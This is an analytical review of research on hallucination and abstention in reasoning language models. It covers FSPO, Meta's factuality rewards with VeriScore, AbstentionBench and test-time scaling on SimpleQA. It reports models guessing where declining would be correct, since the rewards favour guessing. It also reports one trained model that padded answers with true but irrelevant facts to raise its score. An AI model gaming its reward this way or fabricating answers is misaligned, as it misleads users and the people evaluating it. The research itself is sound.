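*R* = *R*<sub>answer</sub> + (*f*<sub>1</sub> + … + *f*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

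*R*<sub>answer</sub> is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Ordinary GRPO would turn this reward into an advantage *A* and apply it to every token in the response. FSPO adjusts it sentence by sentence:

| Sentence | Advantage of its tokens |
|---|---|
| Supported | +\|*A*\| |
| Contradicted | −\|*A*\| |
| Neither | *A* |

Suppose a group has two responses of four sentences each. The first reaches the correct answer with two supported sentences, one contradicted and one neutral, so its reward is 1 + 1/4, or 1.25. The second reaches a wrong answer with one supported sentence, one contradicted and two neutral, so its reward is 0. Their advantages are +1 and −1. Ordinary GRPO would make every token in the first response more likely, including those in the contradicted sentence. FSPO makes that sentence less likely and the supported sentence in the second response more likely.

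Li and Ng trained three models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The figures are percentages before and after FSPO.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
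| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

The model in the first row has 7 billion parameters and was trained with RL only, and its score rose on all three hallucination tests. A small model trained without a cold start therefore doesn't always lose accuracy. Yao and colleagues found lower accuracy in DeepMath-Zero, which also started from Qwen2.5-7B and had RL on mathematics. The tests differ, so the two results don't prove that the factual reward made the difference.

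The HaluEval-QA gains overstate any improvement in factual knowledge. All three models began below chance, so part of the gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer. After FSPO, the first model scored 83.0% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, although V3 has nearly 100 times as many parameters and should store far more facts. HaluEval's question-answering part is also built from HotpotQA, one of the two datasets that supplied FSPO's factual training questions. The TruthfulQA and HalluQA gains, of 12.5 to 29.8 points, are less open to this objection.

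To test which part of the method helped, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same mixture of data in three ways:

1. plain GRPO, with a reward only for the final answer;
2. GRPO with the added factuality reward, but the same advantage for every token in a response;
3. FSPO, with both the factuality reward and the sentence-level adjustment.

FSPO did better than both alternatives on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. This is the study's best evidence about cause, because the model and training questions are the same and only the reward signal differs. However, the comparison uses one starting model and a single hallucination test with known problems. Li and Ng also reported it as training curves rather than final scores. A closed-book test such as SimpleQA would have measured more directly whether the factual reward improved recall.

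More factual data did not always help. Li and Ng varied the number of factual questions from 1,000 to 8,000. HaluEval-QA accuracy improved up to 2,000 questions, but the results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre. Mathematics scores also declined at 8,000.

### Rewarding accurate long answers

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a research team at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing answers several paragraphs long, using a reward for factual accuracy. The team scored each answer with VeriScore, which splits the answer into separate claims, searches the web for evidence and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports each claim. The model being trained had no access to the search results.

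The reward for an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* have support, is:

*R* = *F* / (*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ*W*

The first term measures factual precision and the second measures detail. *W* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the importance of detail, and μ sets the importance of relevance and quality. An answer in the wrong format receives −1.

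For example, an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 has a precision term of 30/41, or 0.73. The detail term adds 0.03 with λ = 0.01, and a favourable judgement adds 0.10 with μ = 0.1. The total is about 0.87.

Relevance needs its own term because a model can get a high score with true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, the team asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

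The team first trained the model with SFT on responses from the original Llama model rather than a stronger one. They generated ten reasoned responses to each of about 3,000 prompts and kept the one with the highest precision. They then trained the model further with GRPO or with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of existing responses and makes the better one more likely. The results below are averages over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

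| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
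| SFT, then GRPO: all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The precision of the team's main model rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. This model was trained with λ = 0, which removed the separate reward for detail from the three-part reward, yet it still gave 23% more supported claims than the original. The "+ 1" in the precision term may have helped, since it penalises very short answers. An answer with a single correct claim scores only 1/2, while one with 50 claims, all correct, scores 50/51.

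The five GRPO versions differ only in the reward, so they isolate its effect better than any comparison of released models. All of them improved precision by at least 22 points. The version rewarded for detail but not relevance had the highest precision, but the judge preferred the original model's answers in almost two thirds of comparisons. The team found that this version added true but general statements that had little to do with the question.

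The study doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the team didn't train a non-reasoning version with the same reward. The study also used versions of VeriScore for both training and evaluation. These ran on different language models, which reduces the risk that the trained model learned to score well with one particular judge, but no human checked the results. Nearly a third of the main model's claims still lacked support.

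### Algorithm, data or reward?

The choice of RL algorithm seems to have little effect on factual results. When Li and Ng replaced GRPO with Reinforce++, FSPO performed almost as well and still clearly outperformed Reinforce++ without the factual reward. In the Meta study, the fairest comparison is between DPO and the GRPO version that rewarded only precision, because the team also chose the DPO pairs by precision. The two models' precision differs by only 1.9 points, and both improved on the original model by more than 22 points.

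SFT doesn't have a consistent effect either. It raised factual precision by 10.9 points when Meta's model was trained on its own most accurate answers, although the model's answers became less detailed. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT on another model's mathematics solutions lowered scores on every non-reasoning test. The two studies used different tasks and tests, so we can't tell from them whether the results differed because of who wrote the training text or what it was about.

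Training on mathematics does not necessarily harm factual performance either. R1-Zero and the 14B RL model of Huan and colleagues both learned from problems with checkable answers and had no reward for true statements. R1-Zero answered more SimpleQA questions than its base model, and the 14B model improved slightly on HeadQA. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero was trained similarly but lost most of its accuracy on TriviaQA, so neither the RL-only pipeline nor the subject of the training problems is enough to explain that loss.

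The strongest causal evidence is about the reward. When researchers changed the reward but kept the model, questions and algorithm the same, factual results changed. The evidence about training data is weaker because the data's subject, author and quantity usually changed together. A direct test would use RL to train one copy of a base model on mathematics and another on factual questions, with the same algorithm and number of updates, and then test both on SimpleQA. Repeating this with a cold start for each copy would show whether the pipeline itself has an effect.

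## Do reasoning models make up more answers, or decline fewer questions?

Reasoning models often do both at once, giving a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have declined. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found this pattern in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* when they made OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b reason for longer. Its wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95.0% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined when it reasoned less.

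In the same study, however, Qwen3-8B declined far more questions with thinking on than with thinking off, and its wrong-answer rate fell by 47 points. Its accuracy barely changed, so accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

### How accuracy and wrong answers rise together

A model's wrong-answer rate depends on how many questions it attempts and how often its attempts fail:

wrong-answer rate = share of questions attempted × share of attempts that are wrong

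If a model attempts more questions and gets the same share of its attempts right, both its accuracy and its wrong-answer rate go up. This happened with Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash. With thinking off, it answered 12.6% of Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA questions correctly and 29.1% wrongly, and declined 58.3%. With thinking on, it answered 22.4% correctly and 48.1% wrongly, and declined 29.5%. Its accuracy among attempted questions was almost the same, at 30.2% with thinking off and 31.8% with thinking on.

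A penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking by accuracy, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) shows by rescoring the SimpleQA results of eight models from 2024. A correct answer earns 1 point, a declined question 0, and a wrong answer −λ. A model that has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score:

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, a model should answer when its chance of being right is more than 1/2, and with λ = 2, when its chance is more than 2/3.

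GPT-4o had the second-highest accuracy of the eight models, at 38.2%, but ranked sixth with λ = 1 because it answered 60.8% of the questions wrongly. Claude 3 Haiku answered only 5.1% correctly but ranked above GPT-4o because it declined three quarters of the questions. All eight models scored below zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher than any of them.

In the same results, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, got 8.1% of the questions right, and GPT-4o mini, a non-reasoning model, got 8.6%. But o1-mini declined more often, so it was wrong on 63.4% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for GPT-4o mini. The two closed models may not share a base model, so this doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training.

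### Questions that nobody could answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested whether models decline when they should. They combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions. Those that call for abstention fall into six groups:

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has established the answer, as with an unsolved scientific problem.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue, for example that some leopards have wings.
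- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training data ended.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on the user's point of view.
- **Underspecified context:** a necessary detail is missing. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.
- **Underspecified intent:** the meaning of the question is unclear, for example because the answer depends on a country that the user didn't name.

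The benchmark also has answerable questions, which reveal whether a model declines too readily. Most models rarely did.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judges whether each response abstains. A response counts as abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for the missing detail or corrects the false premise. The main score is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained. The judge was right on 88% of a sample the team labelled by hand. That sample contained only responses from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the judge could be less reliable on reasoning models' responses.

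Two pairs isolate reasoning training well, because each reasoning model started from the instruct model listed above it.

| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 66% | 78% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1-32B | 43% | 80% |

Recall fell by 20 points in the first pair and 28 in the second, so the "24%" average fall in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. In relative terms, the reasoning models' recall was 30% and 39% lower than their counterparts'. Both were also slightly more accurate on answerable questions.

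*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this with six reasoning models and their instruct versions. In results from four of the six pairs, the instruct models did better at abstaining than at answering. Relative to how well they answered, the reasoning models were much worse at abstaining than the instruct models.

#### Was RL responsible?

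Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that RL with rewards for definite, checkable answers discourages abstention. They tested this on Tülu 3, a series of Llama models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The RL stage lowered average abstention recall from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

These losses are small compared with the 20 points that R1-Distill-Llama-70B lost without any RL of its own. It may have learned from R1 to end with a definite answer. It may also have lost some of the tendency to abstain that came from instruction training. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct abstained on 64% of the questions that called for it, compared with 49% for its base model.

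That difference also matters when choosing a counterpart. R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from the base model Llama-3.1-8B, which had a recall of 44%, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 66%. If the distilled model abstained about as often as its base model, it would show no loss compared with the base model but a large loss compared with the instruct model.

#### How close is this to factual recall?

Kirichenko and colleagues did not separately report the pairs' losses on factual questions. Across models, abstention recall ranged from near perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to near zero on medical questions from which the team had removed the patient's details. The reasoning models also abstained less than their counterparts on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training usually helps most.

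None of these groups matches SimpleQA, where every question has a known answer that a particular model may not have learned. To decline correctly on SimpleQA, a model has to detect that it hasn't learned the answer, whereas on *AbstentionBench* it usually has to detect a problem with the question. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so *AbstentionBench* is only indirect evidence about how often models make up answers to closed-book questions.

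The reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their chain of thought but still gave a definite answer, so failing to abstain doesn't mean a model missed the problem with the question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

### RL on mathematics problems

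In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured refusals in the same models before and after RL. They trained four small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions. Two sets were mathematical. The third, SelfAware, has 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located.

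All four models refused less often after RL. On one of the mathematical sets, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. On SelfAware, the four models' refusal rates after RL were between 1% and 16%.

This happens because, as in DAPO, a wrong answer earns the same reward as "I don't know". Here both earn 0 and a correct answer earns 1, so a guess with even a 5% chance of being correct earns more on average than declining.

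The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. On these problems, only a refusal earned the reward.

| Model | SelfAware refusals after ordinary RL | After RL with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16% | 35% |
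| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1% | 70% |

Shi and colleagues interpret the gains as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The experiment can't establish this, because its only answerable test questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would also have scored close to 100% on SelfAware. Testing the models on factual questions with known answers would distinguish between these explanations.

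The new reward doesn't encourage a model to admit that it has forgotten a fact either. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, "I don't know" still earns 0, so guessing remains the better choice. The method rewards a model for spotting unanswerable questions, which are only part of the problem.

The scoring may also exaggerate the original drop in refusals. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in a box counted as a refusal, so a reply that no aliens are known to exist would have failed. Still, the comparison before and after RL is good evidence that training on problems that all have answers makes models less likely to give the requested refusal.

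### Making a model think for longer

Zhao and colleagues come closer to measuring fabrication in factual recall, because they report correct, wrong and declined answers to closed-book questions. They tested 14 reasoning models on 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions reflect what people commonly want to know. FRAMES questions, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, often combine several facts.

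The team instructed most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of the questions when given it. GPT-4o mini graded the responses and disagreed with human annotators on 2 of 300 sampled cases.

Some models have a setting for reasoning effort or a limit on the number of thinking tokens. The team used budget forcing for the three R1-Distill models and two Qwen3 models. Whenever a model tried to finish its reasoning, the program added the word "Wait" and the model continued, up to 12 times per question.

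Longer reasoning brought no consistent gain in accuracy for most models. Its effect on wrong answers varied:

| Model | Change in wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA | What happened on the questions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Up 25 points | 95.0% of new wrong answers were on questions it had declined before |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Down over 12 points | It declined 88.8% of the questions it stopped getting wrong |
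| Grok-3 mini | Down 4.4 points | It declined 93.1% of the questions it stopped getting wrong |

With 800 questions, the standard error of a difference is at most 2.5 points, so the first two changes are well beyond chance.

The percentages in the last column are less informative than they look, because a new wrong answer can only come from a question the model had previously declined or answered correctly. When a model gets few SimpleQA questions right, most of its new errors must come from questions it had declined. If accuracy stays level and wrong answers rise by 25 points, abstentions must fall by 25 points.

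R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved by declining more questions after longer reasoning, but it still gave wrong answers more often than R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B. The "not attempted" grade can also include responses with no answer at all, and repeatedly preventing a model from finishing could produce some of those.

Using the extra computation to sample 15 responses to each question and take the most common result also increased abstention. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's wrong-answer rate fell by over 15 points. On SimpleQA, the model declined 92.6% of the questions it stopped getting wrong. Accuracy rose by only about a point.

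### Does longer reasoning make a guess look like knowledge?

Zhao and colleagues saw a pattern in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning resembling confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. When asked what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research, the model considered several years at low effort and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested 2005, then wrote that it remembered the year from his CV and from a list on AAAI's website, and finally answered 2005 instead of the correct year, 1993.

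Zhao and colleagues also recorded where the wrong final answer first appeared in the chain of thought. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They take this as a sign that longer reasoning reinforces early errors.

But an answer can appear earlier as a percentage of the reasoning and still come after more tokens. gpt-oss-20b's reasoning became more than eight times as long. If it wrote 100 tokens at low effort and 800 at high effort, the wrong answer would first appear after about 46 and 138 tokens respectively. The measure therefore shows that more of the reasoning came after the model had named the answer, which leaves more room for invented support, but it doesn't show that the model settled on an answer sooner.

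*BARREL* (2025) describes two other patterns in how reasoning models handle factual questions. In "last-minute guessing", a model reasons at length without reaching a conclusion and then abruptly commits to an answer. In "second-thought spiraling", the model finds the right answer but keeps reasoning until it abandons that answer, like the overthinking that Li and Ng observed in R1. Only last-minute guessing would turn a refusal into a wrong answer, while spiraling lowers accuracy instead.

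A model may also decline to answer because it hasn't finished reasoning. When asked the size of a prisoner's bond, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached its limit of 256 thinking tokens before it finished reasoning, and declined to answer. With 512 tokens, it claimed that several news sources agreed on $2 million, but the correct figure was $3,000. The low wrong-answer rate at the smaller limit came partly from unfinished reasoning rather than better judgement.

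These examples make confirmation bias plausible, but they don't prove that it caused the extra errors. A direct test would insert a wrong candidate answer early in a model's reasoning, then measure how often the model gives that answer at the end as it reasons for longer after the insertion.

### What extra thinking can't add

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why longer reasoning has limited value for isolated facts. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers, and nothing in the question or in other facts favours one of them. Someone's birthday is a good example. Let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model and *R* its final response. Mutual information, *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a given question:

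*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

However long a model reasons, its response can't contain more information about the correct answer than the model does, because all its text comes from the same weights. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about its source.

A second result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy. With information measured in bits:

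accuracy ≤ (*I*(*A*; *M*) + 1) / log<sub>2</sub> *m*

An ordinary year has 365 possible birthdays, and log<sub>2</sub> 365 is about 8.5. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, its accuracy can't exceed 1/8.5, or about 12%. This is a loose limit, since a random guess would be right only 0.3% of the time.

If the model answers every such question, at least 88% of its answers must be wrong. If it answers half of them, it must answer at least 38% of all the questions incorrectly. It can avoid errors on facts it has no information about only by declining to answer.

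The limit leaves several kinds of improvement possible:

- **Recalling stored facts.** A model may contain a fact but fail to produce it without reasoning. With thinking on, GPT-5's SimpleQA accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4%, so it must have stored many answers that it didn't give when it barely reasoned.
- **Combining facts.** A model can know when Picasso died and when each album came out, yet need several steps to connect them.
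- **Making an informed guess.** If some answers are more likely than others, a model can do better than the formula for equally likely answers suggests.
- **Using outside sources.** On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard-to-find information, longer reasoning with a search tool raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and lowered its wrong-answer rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, its accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers rose by more than 10 points.
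- **Changing the weights.** The proof compares responses from one fixed model. It doesn't limit what training can do, so it can't predict whether R1 should know more or less than V3.

The limit also doesn't determine how often a model declines. Zhao and colleagues observed that longer reasoning made several models answer more often, but their theory is equally consistent with more refusals.

### Thinking on and off

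The two Qwen3 models provide the study's cleanest comparison of reasoning with no reasoning. Each used the same weights and prompt in both modes.

| Test | Model | Thinking | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 4.7% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 9.9% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-14B | Off | 4.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% | 7.6% |
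| SimpleQA | Qwen3-14B | On | 3.4% | 33.1% | 63.5% | 9.3% |
| FRAMES | Qwen3-8B | Off | 8.3% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 11.4% |
| FRAMES | Qwen3-8B | On | 17.0% | 37.4% | 45.6% | 31.3% |
| FRAMES | Qwen3-14B | Off | 8.6% | 37.0% | 54.4% | 18.9% |
| FRAMES | Qwen3-14B | On | 18.3% | 34.1% | 47.6% | 34.9% |

On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B with thinking gave about 4 fewer correct answers out of 800, a difference well within chance, and about 377 fewer wrong ones. For a user who wants to avoid false statements, this is a large improvement. On FRAMES, thinking roughly doubled both models' accuracy, as expected for questions that require several steps.

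These results seem to contradict the finding that reasoning training reduces abstention, but the two studies made different comparisons. Zhao and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in a trained model and told it to decline when unsure. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after reasoning training, on questions that mostly had no answer. Reasoning training could make a model less inclined to decline by default, even if reasoning itself helps it follow an instruction to decline.

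Changing the prompt made more difference than turning thinking on. When the team dropped the instruction to answer only when sure, Qwen3-8B's wrong-answer rate with thinking on exceeded 90%, compared with 30.0% in the table. Closed models are similarly sensitive to the prompt. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 declined fewer questions with thinking on under a prompt requiring it to use its whole thinking budget, but in *FlagEval Findings Report* it declined more with thinking on.

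### Which studies measure fabrication?

Few of the studies that compare reasoning models with their counterparts report enough to separate false answers from refusals.

| Study | What it reports | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*; Yao and colleagues | Accuracy | Changes in recall, but not in fabrication |
| Yang and colleagues | One score combining accuracy and abstention | Overall performance, but not fabrication separately |
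| Li and Ng | Untruthful answers and wrong choices | Falsehoods, possibly mixed with unusable responses |
| *FlagEval Findings Report* | Correct, wrong and declined answers | Both accuracy and fabrication, but on only 39 questions |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Unjustified answers, but not closed-book recall |
| Shi and colleagues | Refusals of unanswerable questions | Unjustified answers, mainly in mathematics |
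| Zhao and colleagues | Correct, wrong and declined answers | Both accuracy and fabrication, for one model with more or less reasoning |

Separate findings on accuracy and abstention suggest that the distilled models make up more answers. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy was 9.6 points lower than its base model's. It must therefore have given more wrong answers, unless the share of questions it declined rose by at least 9.6 points. R1-Distill-Llama-70B, trained on the same examples, abstained less than its starting model on *AbstentionBench*, so such a large increase seems unlikely. But this inference combines results from different models and kinds of question.

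There is too little evidence to tell whether DeepSeek-R1 fabricates more answers than V3. Yao and colleagues may already have the data to answer this question for all twelve pairs in their study, because their grader used all three SimpleQA grades. Publishing the counts of incorrect and declined answers alongside accuracy would show how many of the lost correct answers became false statements.

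## What happens when the answer is several paragraphs long?

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B both make a larger share of unsupported claims than their counterparts when they write long answers from memory. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Meta, August 2025, revised July 2026) found that this share was on average 10 points higher for R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, and 13 points higher for QwQ-32B than for Qwen2.5-32B. The ranking can reverse on short questions. R1 outscores V3 on SimpleQA, and QwQ-32B outscores Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on *CodeSimpleQA*.

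### How VeriScore scores an answer

A biography can contain dozens of facts, and no reference answer could list every true statement that a model might include. The Meta team therefore used VeriScore, the method behind its training reward, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced in *VERISCORE*. It works in four steps:

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and extracts the claims that evidence could confirm or refute, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." It also reads the neighbouring sentences, so that it can replace "he" with a name. It skips opinions, advice and fiction.
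2. A program enters each claim into Google and keeps up to ten results, with their titles, links and short excerpts.
3. A second language model reads these results. It labels the claim as supported only if they support every part of it, and otherwise as unsupported.
4. The program counts the labels.

Factual precision is *F*/*T*, where *T* is the number of claims in the answer and *F* the number with support. The detail level is *F*, and the hallucination rate in the Meta study is 1 − *F*/*T*. Suppose two models describe the same bridge, with these invented results:

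| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 40 |
| Supported claims (detail level) | 18 | 28 |
| Unsupported claims | 2 | 12 |
| Factual precision | 90% | 70% |

A is more precise, but B gives the reader ten more supported facts, along with ten more unsupported claims.

Song and colleagues combine the two qualities in an F-score, which averages precision with a recall term, the smaller of *F*/*K* and 1. *K* is the number of supported claims they expect from a full answer. If *K* is 30, B scores higher, at 0.80 to A's 0.72. If *K* is 15, A scores higher, at 0.95 to B's 0.82. The Meta team considered *K* too arbitrary and reported precision and detail separately.

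### R1 and QwQ-32B on six benchmarks

The team used six sets of questions:

- **LongFact:** 250 questions about specific objects, written by GPT-4.
- **FAVA:** 141 requests for information that call for facts from several sources.
- **AlpacaFact:** 241 fact-seeking instructions from real users.
- **Biography:** 183 requests for the biography of a named person.
- **FactBench-Hard:** 532 prompts from real conversations, chosen because language models tend to answer them with false statements.
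- **FACTORY-Hard:** difficult prompts that people have checked.

The table gives precision and the number of supported claims per answer in separate columns. The paper lists QwQ's counterpart only as "Qwen 2.5 32B", presumably the instruct version.

| Benchmark | Precision, Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | Detail | Precision, V3 → R1 | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 73.6% → 56.7% (−16.9) | 33.8 → 42.8 | 75.0% → 65.3% (−9.7) | 43.1 → 42.1 |
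| FAVA | 57.8% → 44.3% (−13.5) | 25.2 → 34.0 | 63.0% → 50.8% (−12.2) | 36.6 → 32.2 |
| AlpacaFact | 65.7% → 53.1% (−12.6) | 27.4 → 36.3 | 66.9% → 55.5% (−11.4) | 35.2 → 30.0 |
| Biography | 26.5% → 15.5% (−11.0) | 10.1 → 10.7 | 39.8% → 31.8% (−8.0) | 24.0 → 19.0 |
| FactBench-Hard | 62.2% → 46.1% (−16.1) | 26.1 → 31.5 | 62.9% → 50.1% (−12.8) | 34.2 → 30.5 |
| FACTORY-Hard | 22.6% → 13.9% (−8.7) | 8.9 → 8.8 | 22.3% → 14.8% (−7.5) | 10.9 → 8.0 |
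| Average | 51.4% → 38.3% (−13.1) | 21.9 → 27.3 | 55.0% → 44.7% (−10.3) | 30.7 → 27.0 |

In percentage points, the gap is largest on LongFact for QwQ-32B and on FactBench-Hard for R1. It is smallest on FACTORY-Hard for both, but their counterparts scored only about 22% there, which limited how large the gap could be. Relative to V3's score, R1 did worst on FACTORY-Hard, where its precision was a third lower than V3's, compared with 13% lower on LongFact.

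The Meta team gave no margins of error. Even if every answer were either entirely supported or entirely unsupported, which would make the scores vary most, R1's loss of precision on FactBench-Hard would be about four standard errors. The smaller benchmarks are less conclusive individually, but both reasoning models lost precision on all six.

QwQ-32B resembles answer B in the example, since it gave more supported facts than Qwen2.5-32B but a smaller share of its facts were supported. The extra supported facts came from only four of the benchmarks, and on Biography and FACTORY-Hard the two models gave about the same number. R1 gave fewer supported facts than V3 on every benchmark, so a higher count did not offset its lower share.

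GPT-4o nevertheless preferred the reasoning models' answers when the team asked it to judge how well the answers followed the instructions. It chose R1 over V3 in 55.0% of comparisons and QwQ-32B over Qwen2.5-32B in 68.0%. On FACTORY-Hard it preferred QwQ-32B 75.7% of the time, although only 13.9% of QwQ-32B's claims there were supported.

### Unsupported claims are not always false

VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. Human annotators who labelled 320 claims for Song and colleagues found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and the rest inconclusive. R1's average hallucination rate of 55.3% therefore doesn't mean that more than half of its claims were false.

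Other methods can produce much higher scores. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also used 183 biography prompts from the same source and measured precision of 90.5% to 94.5% for GPT-4o, while V3 scored 39.8% on Biography with VeriScore. The paper's method checks each claim against a Wikipedia page before searching Google, and it agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims. GPT-4o may know more about these people, but part of the difference probably comes from true claims that VeriScore's short search excerpts failed to confirm.

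Errors of this kind don't necessarily exaggerate the gap between two models. Suppose VeriScore accepts 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If a share *p* of a model's claims is true, its measured precision is:

0.80*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) = 0.10 + 0.70*p*

A measured gap of 10 points would then correspond to a real gap of about 14, because errors that affect both models equally make the gap look smaller than it is.

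The result would be misleading if R1's true claims were harder to confirm than V3's. Song and colleagues found that search excerpts often fail to confirm claims that connect facts, such as the claim that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. The excerpts may confirm the victory and the reputation but not the link between them. A model that explains more connections could therefore get a lower precision score without saying anything false. Nobody has checked by hand whether this applies to R1 or QwQ-32B.

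Extraction can also go wrong. In *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), annotators examined 451 claims extracted by SAFE, an older method, and judged 12.7% incomplete, about half of them because a condition was missing. For example, SAFE extracted the claim that the gold price could drop by 20–50% or more, but omitted the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappeared. VeriScore may do better, since annotators preferred its claims to SAFE's 93% of the time, but SAFE's error rate is a reason not to read much into small differences.

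### Do the reasoning models make more claims?

Longer answers tend to be less precise, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested why. They asked GPT-4o for answers of 100 to 500 words and changed nothing else in the prompt. Precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. On other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

The main proposed explanation for why longer answers are less precise is "facts exhaustion". A model asked for a short answer can keep to what it knows best, but a longer answer requires details it is less sure of. As this explanation predicts, precision fell more when GPT-4o kept writing about one topic than when it wrote about several.

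The experiment did not include a reasoning model, but the Meta team's figures allow a rough test. Dividing detail by precision on each benchmark and averaging the results gives an estimate of the claims per answer:

| Model | Supported claims | Estimated unsupported claims | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.9 | 20 | 42 |
| QwQ-32B | 27.3 | 43 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.7 | 25 | 55 |
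| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0 | 32 | 59 |

The totals are probably somewhat high. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same calculation gives 51 claims, while the team's own counts add up to 46.

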